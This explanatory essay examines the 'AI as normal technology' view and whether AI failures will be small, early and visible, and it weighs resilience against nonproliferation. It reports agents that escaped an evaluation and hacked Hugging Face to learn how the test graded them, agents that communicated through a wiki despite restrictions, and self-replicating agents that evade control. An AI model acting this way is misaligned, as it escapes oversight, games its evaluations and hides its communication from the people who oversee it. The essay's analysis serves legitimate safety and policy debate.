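# The normal-technology view that AI failures will be gradual and visible

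## What the normal-technology view is

The normal-technology view is that artificial intelligence (AI) is a powerful but ordinary general-purpose technology, that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and that societies should treat it as one. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, are used across most of an economy. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the view in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They argue against the view that AI is like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent (far more capable than people at nearly everything).

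Much of the disagreement is about how much warning people will get. If AI spreads the way electricity did, people should notice most of its failures early enough to fix the causes. Otherwise, a disaster could happen before anyone has had a smaller failure to learn from.

### The essay and its sequels

Narayanan is a professor and directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where Kapoor is a doctoral candidate. Their first book together, *AI Snake Oil* (2024), exposed dubious and harmful uses of AI, and they ran a newsletter under the same title. In the 2025 essay they turned from the AI of the day to the next few decades, and the essay's reception surprised them. In September 2025 they renamed the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, after the essay, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). They now claim over 60,000 readers on its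 *About us* page.

They admit that some of this was luck. Two weeks before the essay came out, a group of forecasters released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence follows within a few years. Readers began to treat the two as opposite ends of a scale. The contrast has lasted. In *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an October episode of his New York Times podcast, Klein (2026) discussed with Narayanan whether AI is a kind of "alien mind" or something more normal.

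The later essays mostly apply the framework to particular questions. "AGI is not a milestone" (May 2025) argues that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means a system that could do all economically valuable work. Other essays deal with science, legal services and software engineering. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2026) discusses a series of cases in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. They call this essay of more than 13,000 words their most substantial writing on AI safety since the original.

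Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding the original essay into their next book. In September 2025, they planned to finish it in late 2026 and publish it in 2027. They still describe the book as in progress in their list of essays, which runs to August 2026, but give no publication date.

### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal technology as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe current AI as a tool, and say that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence does not help anyone understand its effects on society. They predict that this will stay true for the foreseeable future and that the large economic and social changes will take decades. Their prescription is that people should stay in control of AI, which they think is possible without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough.

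A reader can accept one of these claims and reject another. Many people who expect superintelligence would agree that the chatbots of 2025 were tools. The prescription also makes the prediction harder to test. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call the view as much a prescription as a prediction, and they allow that human and political choices could lead to very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. So if AI did escape control, a defender could blame those choices and keep the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor do make some testable predictions, though, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

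The core of the thesis, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, is that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Many steps separate a laboratory advance from an effect on society, and individuals, firms and governments can influence what happens at each one. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the claim about deployment very weak, almost a tautology. It is stronger than it looks, because it largely rules out serious harm from a system that its developer is still building or testing.

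### From invention to diffusion

They take the chain from diffusion-of-innovations theory, the study of how new practices spread through a society. In the original essay they define its parts as follows:

- **Invention** is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots), that improve what AI can do.
- **Innovation** is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use.
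- **Adoption** is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the technology.
- **Diffusion** is the wider social process through which adoption rises. For a sufficiently disruptive technology it may require changes to organisations, social norms and laws.

A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, illustrates the terms with examples from law practice. Training the next version of a language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on top of it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt that tool widely is diffusion. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give a programming example that goes from language models to an AI code editor, then to individuals who make simple apps with it, and finally to extreme personalisation, presumably software that fits each user. The slides divide the end of this sequence into early adoption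 and adaptation because different things slow them down. Early adoption requires users to learn new habits, which is slow but fairly predictable. Adaptation requires institutional reform, which takes an unpredictable amount of time because it depends on many parties acting together.

Under these definitions, making a model available does not count as diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but Narayanan and Kapoor are interested in how many of them use it, for how long and for what.

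The view's main historical model is the electrification of factories, drawn from the work of the economic historian Paul A. David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos were widespread, but their benefits did not appear in the productivity statistics. Inertia was part of the reason, but factory owners who tried electric power also found that it brought no substantial gain in efficiency. The gains came once they redesigned the whole layout of the factory around the logic of the production line. This required new ways of organising work and controlling processes, which firms could discover only through experiments across many industries. Workers ended up with more autonomy, so firms also had to hire and train differently.

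Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are assuming AI and electricity are similar enough for the usual patterns to hold, unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. The example is also limited because productivity statistics measure benefits, and harms need not follow the same timetable. Bad wiring could start a fire in a factory's first week of electric power, before the owner had rebuilt the plant to profit from it.

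They partly concede this point in the guide, where they write that their economic and safety arguments overlap little and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The economic argument is that better capabilities will not by themselves overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. Electrification supports the economic argument, but the expectation that failures will be visible and correctable needs separate support.

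### What Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that AI is unimportant. The second sentence of their essay compares it to electricity, and Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, also clarifies this for readers who stop at the title. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but doubted that it would convey their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

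Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict that AI capabilities will stall. They expect slow impacts even if capabilities keep advancing fast, so they say a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against their view. Interest in their essay rose after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many users, and they thought these new readers might have misunderstood this point. A record score in 2026 on a benchmark (a standard test of what models can do) does not refute the view, although rapid use of the same model in hospitals or power grids would be evidence against it.

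They also do not think that the social effects of AI are predictable. AI companions, and the mental-health crises that the press calls "AI psychosis", took most observers by surprise. Many people had expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, but this had not materialised when they wrote the guide. They call the social landscape three to five years ahead "anyone's guess", even considering only the spread of existing capabilities. If they are right, harm will be hard to prevent by foresight, and they conclude that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects they did not foresee. The view therefore relies heavily on noticing failures and responding to them.

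The authors are still called "AI skeptics". They don't name anyone who uses the label, but they say their view could pass for a skeptical one only in "the Silicon Valley bubble". People who expect superintelligence in a few years will take a forecast of decades as doubt, and the authors' years of work on AI products that fail probably add to the impression. Outside the bubble, they see themselves as closer to the middle, and they place their expectations about labour toward the aggressive end of what economists predict.

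People outside Silicon Valley have also questioned the word "normal". In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal". Narayanan uses the word to convey that ordinary measures, such as helping people retrain for new jobs, have time to work. He replied that they would be useless if the transformation took a year or two, because nothing could work fast enough. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on AI in education, Watters (2026), a critic of AI, objects to "normal" as rhetoric.

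### Where the view stops

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it. They have argued since 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because nobody has a class of similar past events or a precise model to base them on. That criticism is fair, but a claim about the median outcome doesn't settle how likely extreme outcomes are, so someone could agree with the claim and still worry a good deal about unlikely catastrophes.

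The essay also leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. It therefore doesn't address whether failures of military systems would be gradual or whether the public would hear of them.

The essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's, in which people and organisations keep control and more and more human work consists of supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what comes after that. They argue that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it made sense to prepare for an industrial world, but trying to predict computers would have been futile. Critics press hardest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. In the body of the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that their framework survives it, because many limits on AI's power lie outside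 the AI and better technical design cannot remove them. In a footnote they grant that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong about the whole thesis rather than part of it.

### Terms for failures and warnings

**Misalignment** is behaviour of an AI system that goes against the intent of its developer or user. It differs from misuse, where a person means harm and the system helps. In a well-known small example, a game-playing agent that was supposed to race a boat learned to keep circling one spot, hitting the same targets for points, and never headed for the finish line. The scoring rule rewarded this, but it did not capture what the designers wanted.

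An **open-weight model** is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and change it. The developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Such models matter here because Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access to AI over restricting who may have it.

A **precursor incident** is a smaller failure that comes before a larger one of the same kind and could help people prevent it, such as a near miss between two aircraft before a collision. A **warning shot** is an incident alarming enough to make people act but small enough to leave them time to do so. The terms are easy to confuse, but a precursor warns nobody if it goes unnoticed, and an incident can frighten a government into acting against the wrong danger.

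Narayanan does not assume that societies learn quickly. He told Mounk that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to catch up with the effects of social media, and he expects similar trouble with AI. The incidents of 2026 raise a different problem. In the best-known one, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount it, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was grading them. The failure came to light and people could study it, but it began before any customer had deployed the agents, a stage at which the view leads one to expect little harm. Failures are useful as lessons only if several conditions hold at once, including conditions on where harm arises and how fast people correct it, and the evidence for them is uneven.

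## Why its authors expect failures to be small, early and visible

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try an AI system on minor jobs first and give it consequential ones only after it has done the minor ones well. A serious flaw should then turn up in a minor job, where it does little damage and somebody is checking the results. Their argument depends on this order because, even if AI does harm mainly through deployment, the harm could be large if a firm deployed a dangerous system everywhere on its first day.

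### How a system earns a consequential role

They use their main example to respond to the paperclip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment about misalignment. In it, someone gives a very capable AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes the goal literally, works out that power over the world would help, and turns everything into paperclips, including the resources people need to survive.

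In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people would catch an AI that follows orders too literally before putting it in charge of anything important. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and people would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They call this a fundamental feature of how organisations adopt technology, "not a lucky accident".

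The argument works because a system without common sense lacks it on small tasks as well as large ones, so small tasks are a reliable test. The flaw also makes the system bad at its job. The boat-racing agent that circled for points was trained on a single objective over a long period, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents built this way to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real settings. Small tasks would be a much less reliable test of a system that understood its orders but behaved only while people were watching. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that possibility as an engineering problem.

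In the normal-technology view, other safeguards supplement trial and error. Audits before release, and at intervals afterwards, should catch some failures in advance. Monitoring lets people step in when a running system departs from its expected behaviour. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers stop a system that passes a preset limit. In some fields the law also forces developers to be careful. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses.

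The paperclip scenario requires all of this to fail, and Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, because more observation is unlikely to reveal whether a war is coming. The asteroid comparison is helpful, but it depends on the assumption that the decisive observations can come before the impact.

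### Why no capability threshold should matter

Moving an AI system gradually from one job to the next gives little protection if it can suddenly become dangerous in between. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no such threshold, contrasting AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether it worked and its use had immediate consequences. They expect neither to be true of AGI. When OpenAI released its o3 model, for example, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement.

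Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, which is its capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. Capability is a property of the system, while power depends on what people connect the system to and let it do. For example, writing difficult software from scratch is a capability, but a system gains power when someone allows it to order materials or direct experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, includes both in his definition of "powerful AI". If people keep deciding how much power to give AI systems, there is no level of capability at which people lose control.

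This seems right for a system that needs permission to act. It's less convincing in computer security, where a system good enough at finding weaknesses can gain access nobody gave it. Cotra and Narayanan discuss such a case in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had mentioned surviving in the wild and avoiding shutdown as abilities to watch for. Narayanan replied that people should assume every model will be able to escape and copy itself, and that safety shouldn't depend on this being difficult.

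He is optimistic because he expects weak models to spread first, so people can build defences that improve as the models do. He compares the result to an immune system. He worries more about safety measures that keep a danger away entirely until they fail, because the first model people had to deal with might then be very strong.

Cotra suggested to Narayanan that he was assuming there would be a clear warning sign before it was too late, and he agreed. If no sign came, he said, the most likely reason would be that people had not been doing enough of the right kinds of measurement. She then asked why he expected progress to be continuous enough to give plenty of warning. He replied that he thought it would be continuous by default, and that researchers could help make it so by structuring their work properly. He added that dropping this assumption would be very bad for policy, because people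 could then demand costly preparations for almost anything, including aliens landing tomorrow. This is a reason to distrust some arguments for precaution, but it is not evidence that warnings will come.

The view therefore depends mostly on measurement. Cotra asked what should happen if the first proper trial showed that AI could already talk high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped that earlier tests would have shown how close the danger was, and he preferred to respond by controlling other bottlenecks, such as the materials needed for synthesis. But he accepted that some version of a pause could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the capability from attackers. So he doesn't think people must wait for an actual attack to learn from, since a test can provide the same warning as a small failure if someone runs it in time.

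Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in *AGI is not a milestone* that recursive self-improvement might bring "some discontinuities in impact" even if wide diffusion stayed slow, so they want early warning systems for it. In the 2025 AI as Normal Technology guide, they describe a plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system for capability thresholds in various domains. Although they reject the importance of thresholds, they explain that reaching such thresholds is necessary but not always sufficient for transformative effects, and would put much more strain on their own theory.

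### Three failures and what people learned from them

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contains several short examples of failure and response. Three of them show the learning process at different stakes.

Epic, a medical-software company, supplied hospitals with a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One cause was an error in the training data, which included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The model was therefore relying partly on a consequence of the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. In real use, an early warning has to come before a doctor prescribes antibiotics, so the model lacked the information that had made it seem accurate.

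Outside researchers found the poor performance. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2021 validation study by Andrew Wong and colleagues, and an October 2022 news report about Epic's overhaul of the algorithm. This is the learning process Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but it started late. The study's title calls the model "widely implemented", so many hospitals were presumably using it before outsiders showed how badly it worked. The failure was also hard to see from inside one ward, because doctors miss sepsis without any software, and only comparing alerts with outcomes across many patients would show that the tool was at fault.

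In early 2023, the Bing chatbot known as Sydney behaved erratically during long conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected anyone to go beyond a few turns. Any user who kept typing could find the problem. Kevin Roose of the New York Times did, and he published an account of a conversation that had left him "deeply unsettled". Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss what Microsoft, Bing's owner, changed afterwards, so their example illustrates how failures are detected better than how they are corrected.

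They also mention Google's Gemini image generator, which Google had seemingly never tested on historical figures, and remark that "fortunately" neither application was highly consequential. That word is hard to reconcile with the claim about the paperclip robot. If organisations reliably start with low-stakes applications, the low stakes in these two cases should have had little to do with luck.

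In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices in the United States plunged and then quickly recovered most of their losses. Automated high-frequency trading may have played a part. Market prices are public, so nobody needed an investigation to see that something had gone wrong. New curbs on trading followed, such as circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp fall. Circuit breakers work whatever caused the fall, so they could help even if nobody established how much the algorithms had contributed. Narayanan and Kapoor take the episode as a model for regulating new consequential uses of AI as they arise. But here too, the automated systems were already doing consequential work before the failure that led to the new rules.

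Only Sydney fits the paperclip-robot pattern well. The sepsis tool and the trading algorithms were already in important roles when they failed, and the failures people learned from were survivable but not minor. The cases show that institutions can correct AI systems after a failure, but not how often they do, because a failure nobody noticed would not be on a list like this.

### What usable feedback requires

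Narayanan and Kapoor do not list the conditions under which failures teach people enough, soon enough. The five assumptions below are a reconstruction of what their expectation needs, and they might word them differently:

1. Harm comes through deployment.
2. Deployment is staged by stakes, with minor jobs before consequential ones.
3. Small failures resemble large ones.
4. People notice failures and trace them to their causes.
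5. Correction outpaces the rise in stakes.

A trial on minor jobs comes too late if harm can begin while a developer is still building or testing a system. Harm began at that stage in the Hugging Face case, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe other OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate during evaluations, despite restrictions against it. In 2025, Cotra feared more broadly that companies would use AI almost entirely to speed up their own research, so that outsiders would feel the effects late and suddenly. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believes AI systems have to learn much of what they need through deployment, but he supported transparency measures that would reveal it if it happened.

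Whether AI failures start small depends partly on how AI learns. Cotra describes a range of possibilities, from a single brilliant algorithm that someone invents in a basement to systems that need billions of data points for each specific job. She hopes for the latter, because harms would first appear in smaller forms and people would have many chances to deal with them. But she found it plausible that development would end up near the other end of the range, with skills from games and simulations carrying over to real work. Such a system could already be able to do most jobs when it is first put to work, and few people would have seen anything like it before.

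Introducing AI in stages is also a choice, and a firm that skips the minor jobs may first discover a flaw where it does serious damage. In *Lab vs. Life*, an essay whose draft Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed, Steve Newman reduces their view to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and so intelligent that it departs from the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will not abandon caution and take humans out of the loop, though Newman notes that more capable AI would make doing so more tempting.

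Attackers have no reason to deploy AI in stages. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. The paperclip robot example involves a flawed system and careful users, so we can learn very little from it about working systems in the hands of malicious users.

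If small failures don't resemble large ones, people could fix hundreds of them and be no safer from the failures that matter most. A fix for a chatbot that misbehaves after many turns may carry over to other chatbots, but it probably won't help much against an agent that copies itself onto other machines. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this kind of agent themselves, as one of a few reasons why their optimism about accidents might not hold. In their example, a relatively inconspicuous deployer loses control of an agent, which "escapes" and multiplies. They treat this as a misalignment risk, and their main answers to misalignment are the paperclip robot example and defences outside the AI system.

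Noticing a failure is often easier than tracing its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media. After a transport accident, people can usually attribute the harm to a product failure, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Social media companies have been blamed for many social ills, but it is extremely hard to establish whether they are responsible, and the research remains contested. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to be like transport and others like social media. When people can't trace a harm to its cause, they may argue for years over whether there is anything to fix, or fix the wrong thing.

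Public records reveal only some failures. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, takes its incidents from the news, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that this favors newsworthy ones. A hospital tool that misses cases unnoticed is less likely to be included than a chatbot that alarms a journalist, at least until someone publishes a study. Narayanan and Kapoor want adverse-event reporting requirements and protection for whistleblowers, which suggests that they don't expect failures to become visible without some effort.

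People can also learn the right lesson too late. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the slow pace of regulation is a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility, and transport has since had over a century to develop its standards. The two publications on Epic's tool came out 14 months apart. A delay like that may be tolerable when a tool has one function and stays in one kind of workplace, but it is more worrying if the same underlying model gains new abilities and is given more important jobs in the meantime.

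### How many small failures come before a large one

Even if every failure has the same underlying cause, the number of useful warnings depends on how often failures are very large. Suppose the chance that an incident's severity exceeds *s*, measured in dollars lost or any other unit, is proportional to *s* to the power of minus *a*. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail, with a larger share of extreme incidents. The values of *a* below are illustrations, not estimates for AI.

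With *a* = 1, raising the threshold from 100 to 1,000 makes incidents above it ten times rarer, so there are ten incidents above 100 for each one above 1,000. With *a* = 0.5, they become only about three times rarer, because the square root of 10 is about 3.2. Those three or so incidents above 100 include the one above 1,000, which leaves about two smaller ones to learn from.

| | *a* = 2 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 |
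|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents above 100 for each one above 1,000 | 100 | 10 | about 3 |
| Share of incidents above 10 that exceed 1,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that at least one of the first five incidents above 10 exceeds 1,000 | 0.05% | 5% | 41% |

The bottom row applies if incidents are independent and nobody corrects anything between them. If institutions need about five incidents to understand a problem and respond, they will almost always get them before a very large one when *a* is 2, and usually when *a* is 1. When *a* is 0.5, they have a 41% chance of suffering a very large incident first.

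It would also be hard to tell from experience which of these worlds we are in, because most failures are small in all of them. Five incidents in a row would stay below 1,000 about 95% of the time with *a* = 1 and 59% of the time with *a* = 0.5, so a short run of minor incidents is only slight evidence for the lighter tail. Average damage is also a poor guide when *a* is 1 or less. A single new incident can outweigh all the earlier ones, so the average does not stabilise as incidents accumulate, at least until the damage reaches some physical limit.

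Narayanan and Kapoor themselves imagine a case that could make the tail heavy, in which an AI agent controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophically widespread data loss when it misbehaves. The same fault in an app with a thousand users would be a nuisance. They argue that such a concentration of power is a bigger problem than the accident, and it is one of their reasons for favouring decentralisation. Their expectation of small failures therefore depends partly on how many people rely on the same system, which better testing would not change.

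The calculation also puts small and large incidents on one curve, which makes sense only if they share a cause. The paperclip robot and the paperclip maximiser do share one, since both take an order too literally, so the robot's errand to the store is evidence about the maximiser. But if a large failure depends on an ability that minor jobs never require, small failures could be common and well understood and still provide almost no evidence about how likely the large one is.

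## Resilience and wide access instead of nonproliferation

Small failures may reveal little about a much larger one, so Narayanan and Kapoor also want societies to be able to absorb harm that nobody predicted. They call this resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models, export controls on chips and bans on open weights.

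### Four ways to govern a risky technology

The idea comes from Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, legal scholars at Arizona State University. In *Resilience* (2017), they classify the tools for governing new technologies by when the tools take effect and whether they let the technology go ahead. The examples in the table are theirs.

| | Lets the technology go ahead | Restricts the technology |
|---|---|---|
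| Before harm | Risk analysis: estimate the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level (a new chemical) | Precaution: hold the technology back until someone shows that it is safe (genetic modification of a flu virus) |
| After harm | Resilience: limit the damage and recover (artificial intelligence) | Liability: make whoever caused the harm pay (a self-driving car accident) |

A local electricity network is resilient if few homes lose power in a severe storm and the company reconnects those homes quickly. The company has to prepare before the storm, although the preparations only help once it hits. Similarly, a developer could build monitoring or a "kill switch" into an AI system before anything goes wrong.

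Narayanan and Kapoor agree that risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly, because the risks are so hard to identify before deployment. They think liability works better, but it is often difficult to prove what caused a harm, and the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful technology. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they also broaden the definition of resilience slightly to include making harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a model's weights or a sudden improvement in what attackers can do.

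The 2017 article supports the normal-technology argument for resilience less than it might seem to. Marchant and Stevens assigned AI to resilience because the risks of superintelligence seemed "diffuse and distant" at the time. They accept that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible, which is why they want precaution for modified flu viruses. If an AI model could help someone make such a virus, their reasoning would seem to favour precaution for that capability, even if resilience were still better for most uses of AI. A kill switch also wouldn't work on downloaded copies of an open-weight model. In its summary of the article, the ASU College of Law adds that resilience measures cannot and should not entirely replace risk analysis and precaution.

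### What the policy includes

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups:

- Broad social resilience, such as protecting the free press and fair labour markets.
- Groundwork for better defences and policy, including research on AI risks, transparency from developers of high-stakes systems and more technical expertise in government.
- Direct measures that should help whatever AI becomes, such as early warning systems, adverse-event reporting, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.
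- Wider access and less central control, through competition, open model releases, AI tools for defenders and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people who disagree about superintelligence can still agree on all their proposals except wider access and decentralisation. They admit that these two measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they recommend pursuing them cautiously for now while preparing to change course.

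Unlike a decision to split up regulators, a decision to allow open models would be difficult to reverse, because a government cannot recall a published model. Narayanan and Kapoor also count the sudden spread of a capability through an open-weight release among the shocks a resilient society must handle. Their policy would therefore cause some of the shocks it is meant to prepare society for, and it makes sense only if open access helps defenders enough to outweigh them.

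It is also possible to support stronger defences without supporting open releases. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) propose reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they think that restricting AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. But they propose adaptation as a complement to controls on development and diffusion.

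### Defending the target instead of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing to explain why they would put the main defences outside the AI model. An attacker trying to break into a large company might scan social media for employees who have posted personal details, write each of them a persuasive email, and then use any passwords they give away. A language model could help with each step, but writing a persuasive email is not malicious in itself. The attacker's own software connects the steps, and the model that writes the email receives no information showing whether it is for marketing or fraud.

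A developer could try to solve this by giving the model much more information about its users. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would violate the security principle of least privilege, under which each component of a system gets only the access it needs. It would also create a new store of personal data for attackers to steal. They accept that training a model to refuse harmful requests deters casual attackers, but they expect determined ones to get around it.

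"AI as Normal Technology" favours defences downstream of the model, at the points where an attack has to succeed. Against phishing, email filters can catch suspicious messages, browsers can block malicious sites, operating systems can prevent unauthorised access, and companies can train their staff. These defences work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to control dangerous materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

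But phishing is a favourable example for resilience. Attacks are frequent and most do limited damage, so defenders have had decades of practice. Defenders against an engineered pandemic would have much less experience, and a screening failure could cause irreversible harm. The argument that a model cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones is also weaker for requests with few innocent explanations.

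Whether wide access makes people safer depends on the offence-defence balance. Narayanan and Kapoor want to assess this separately for each domain instead of measuring only how much AI helps attackers. Their best evidence comes from software security. Fuzzers run software on unusual inputs to find the ones that make it fail, and symbolic execution engines analyse the paths a program could take, using symbols in place of specific inputs. In a reply to Thompson that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that such tools have been "superhuman" at finding vulnerabilities for years, and that anyone could download them.

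Attackers and defenders could both use automated tools to find software vulnerabilities, but defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing, and the cyberdefence industry paid for much of the development. The tools became a core part of defence. Google has since added language models to the fuzzers it uses on open-source software, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that the fuzzers now find potential security problems more effectively.

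This is good evidence that open access to a dangerous tool can help defenders, but weaker evidence that access to AI agents will. A fuzzer typically finds a fault, and a person must then work out how to exploit it, whereas government evaluators now test whether AI models can develop the exploits themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful. When malware first spread across the internet, attackers briefly had a huge advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

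### Why they reject nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce nonproliferation for long. Many organisations have published complete code, data and training methods, so the knowledge to build capable models is already widespread. The cost of training a leading model is insignificant for a nation state, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep reducing it for everyone else. Nuclear nonproliferation was somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent bottleneck for AI.

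Kapoor and Narayanan expect nonproliferation to lead governments to increasingly intrusive measures. Malicious actors could ignore a licence requirement. Governments could monitor large data centres, but this would help less once people could train dangerous models in smaller ones. Governments might then restrict open models, access to closed models over the internet, and perhaps what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to specify where they would stop.

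The other main objection in "AI as Normal Technology" is that nonproliferation relies on a single barrier. If someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, that barrier fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it may have few other defences. Restrictions would also leave fewer companies in the market, so more applications would depend on the same model and share its weaknesses. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows and had the same weaknesses. And if only a few companies had the most advanced models, only their employees could do safety research that required deep access.

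This is a strong case against relying on restrictions alone. But a restriction that will eventually fail can still be useful if people build other defences in the meantime, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept milder restrictions for this reason. They call US export controls on chips "a modest intervention" and think that voluntary evaluations before release, done well, could give defenders more time.

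### The case for restricting access

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google), and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI) argued for nonproliferation in a 2025 paper. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes their argument as unusually clear. She disagrees with their conclusion but accepts most of the reasoning behind it: advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, and enough people want to do such things that some will try. Societies cannot reliably stop them at present, and one successful attack could kill thousands or even millions of people.

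Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments track advanced chips to stop them from spreading, that developers secure the weights of models that could do great harm, and that technical safeguards make those models less helpful to attackers. They treat rivalry between great powers separately, proposing that states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the projects of any that try.

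The case for nonproliferation only requires a model that gives a small group the means to cause mass death, not a superintelligent AI that turns against people. Societies tolerate the spread of most dangerous tools because one person can do only limited damage with them. If AI removed that limit, waiting to learn from the first serious attack would be a terrible strategy. Resilience has its own enforcement problem, because thousands of hospitals, utilities and laboratories would have to improve their defences, whereas only a few companies train the most capable models.

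Narayanan and Kapoor reply that bioterrorism is as much an internet risk as an AI risk, since information about biological weapons is already online. Restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment should work wherever attackers get their information. But a model that answers questions and corrects mistakes could help a novice more than documents can. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how much of the difficulty of making a weapon lies in the materials and laboratory skills that AI does not supply.

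### Normal for jobs, abnormal for danger

Derek Thompson is sympathetic to the normal-technology view of the economy. In May 2026, he noted that US unemployment was below 5%, economic growth was average, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable. But he worries about AI that rapidly improves itself and develops dangerous abilities. He writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

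Thompson objects, in Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, that AI has emergent capabilities that even its developers do not foresee, so its risks could appear quickly in many new domains. He concludes that governments may need extraordinary powers, including the power to stop companies from releasing some products. On this view, AI could be a normal technology in its effects on jobs but not in the dangers it poses.

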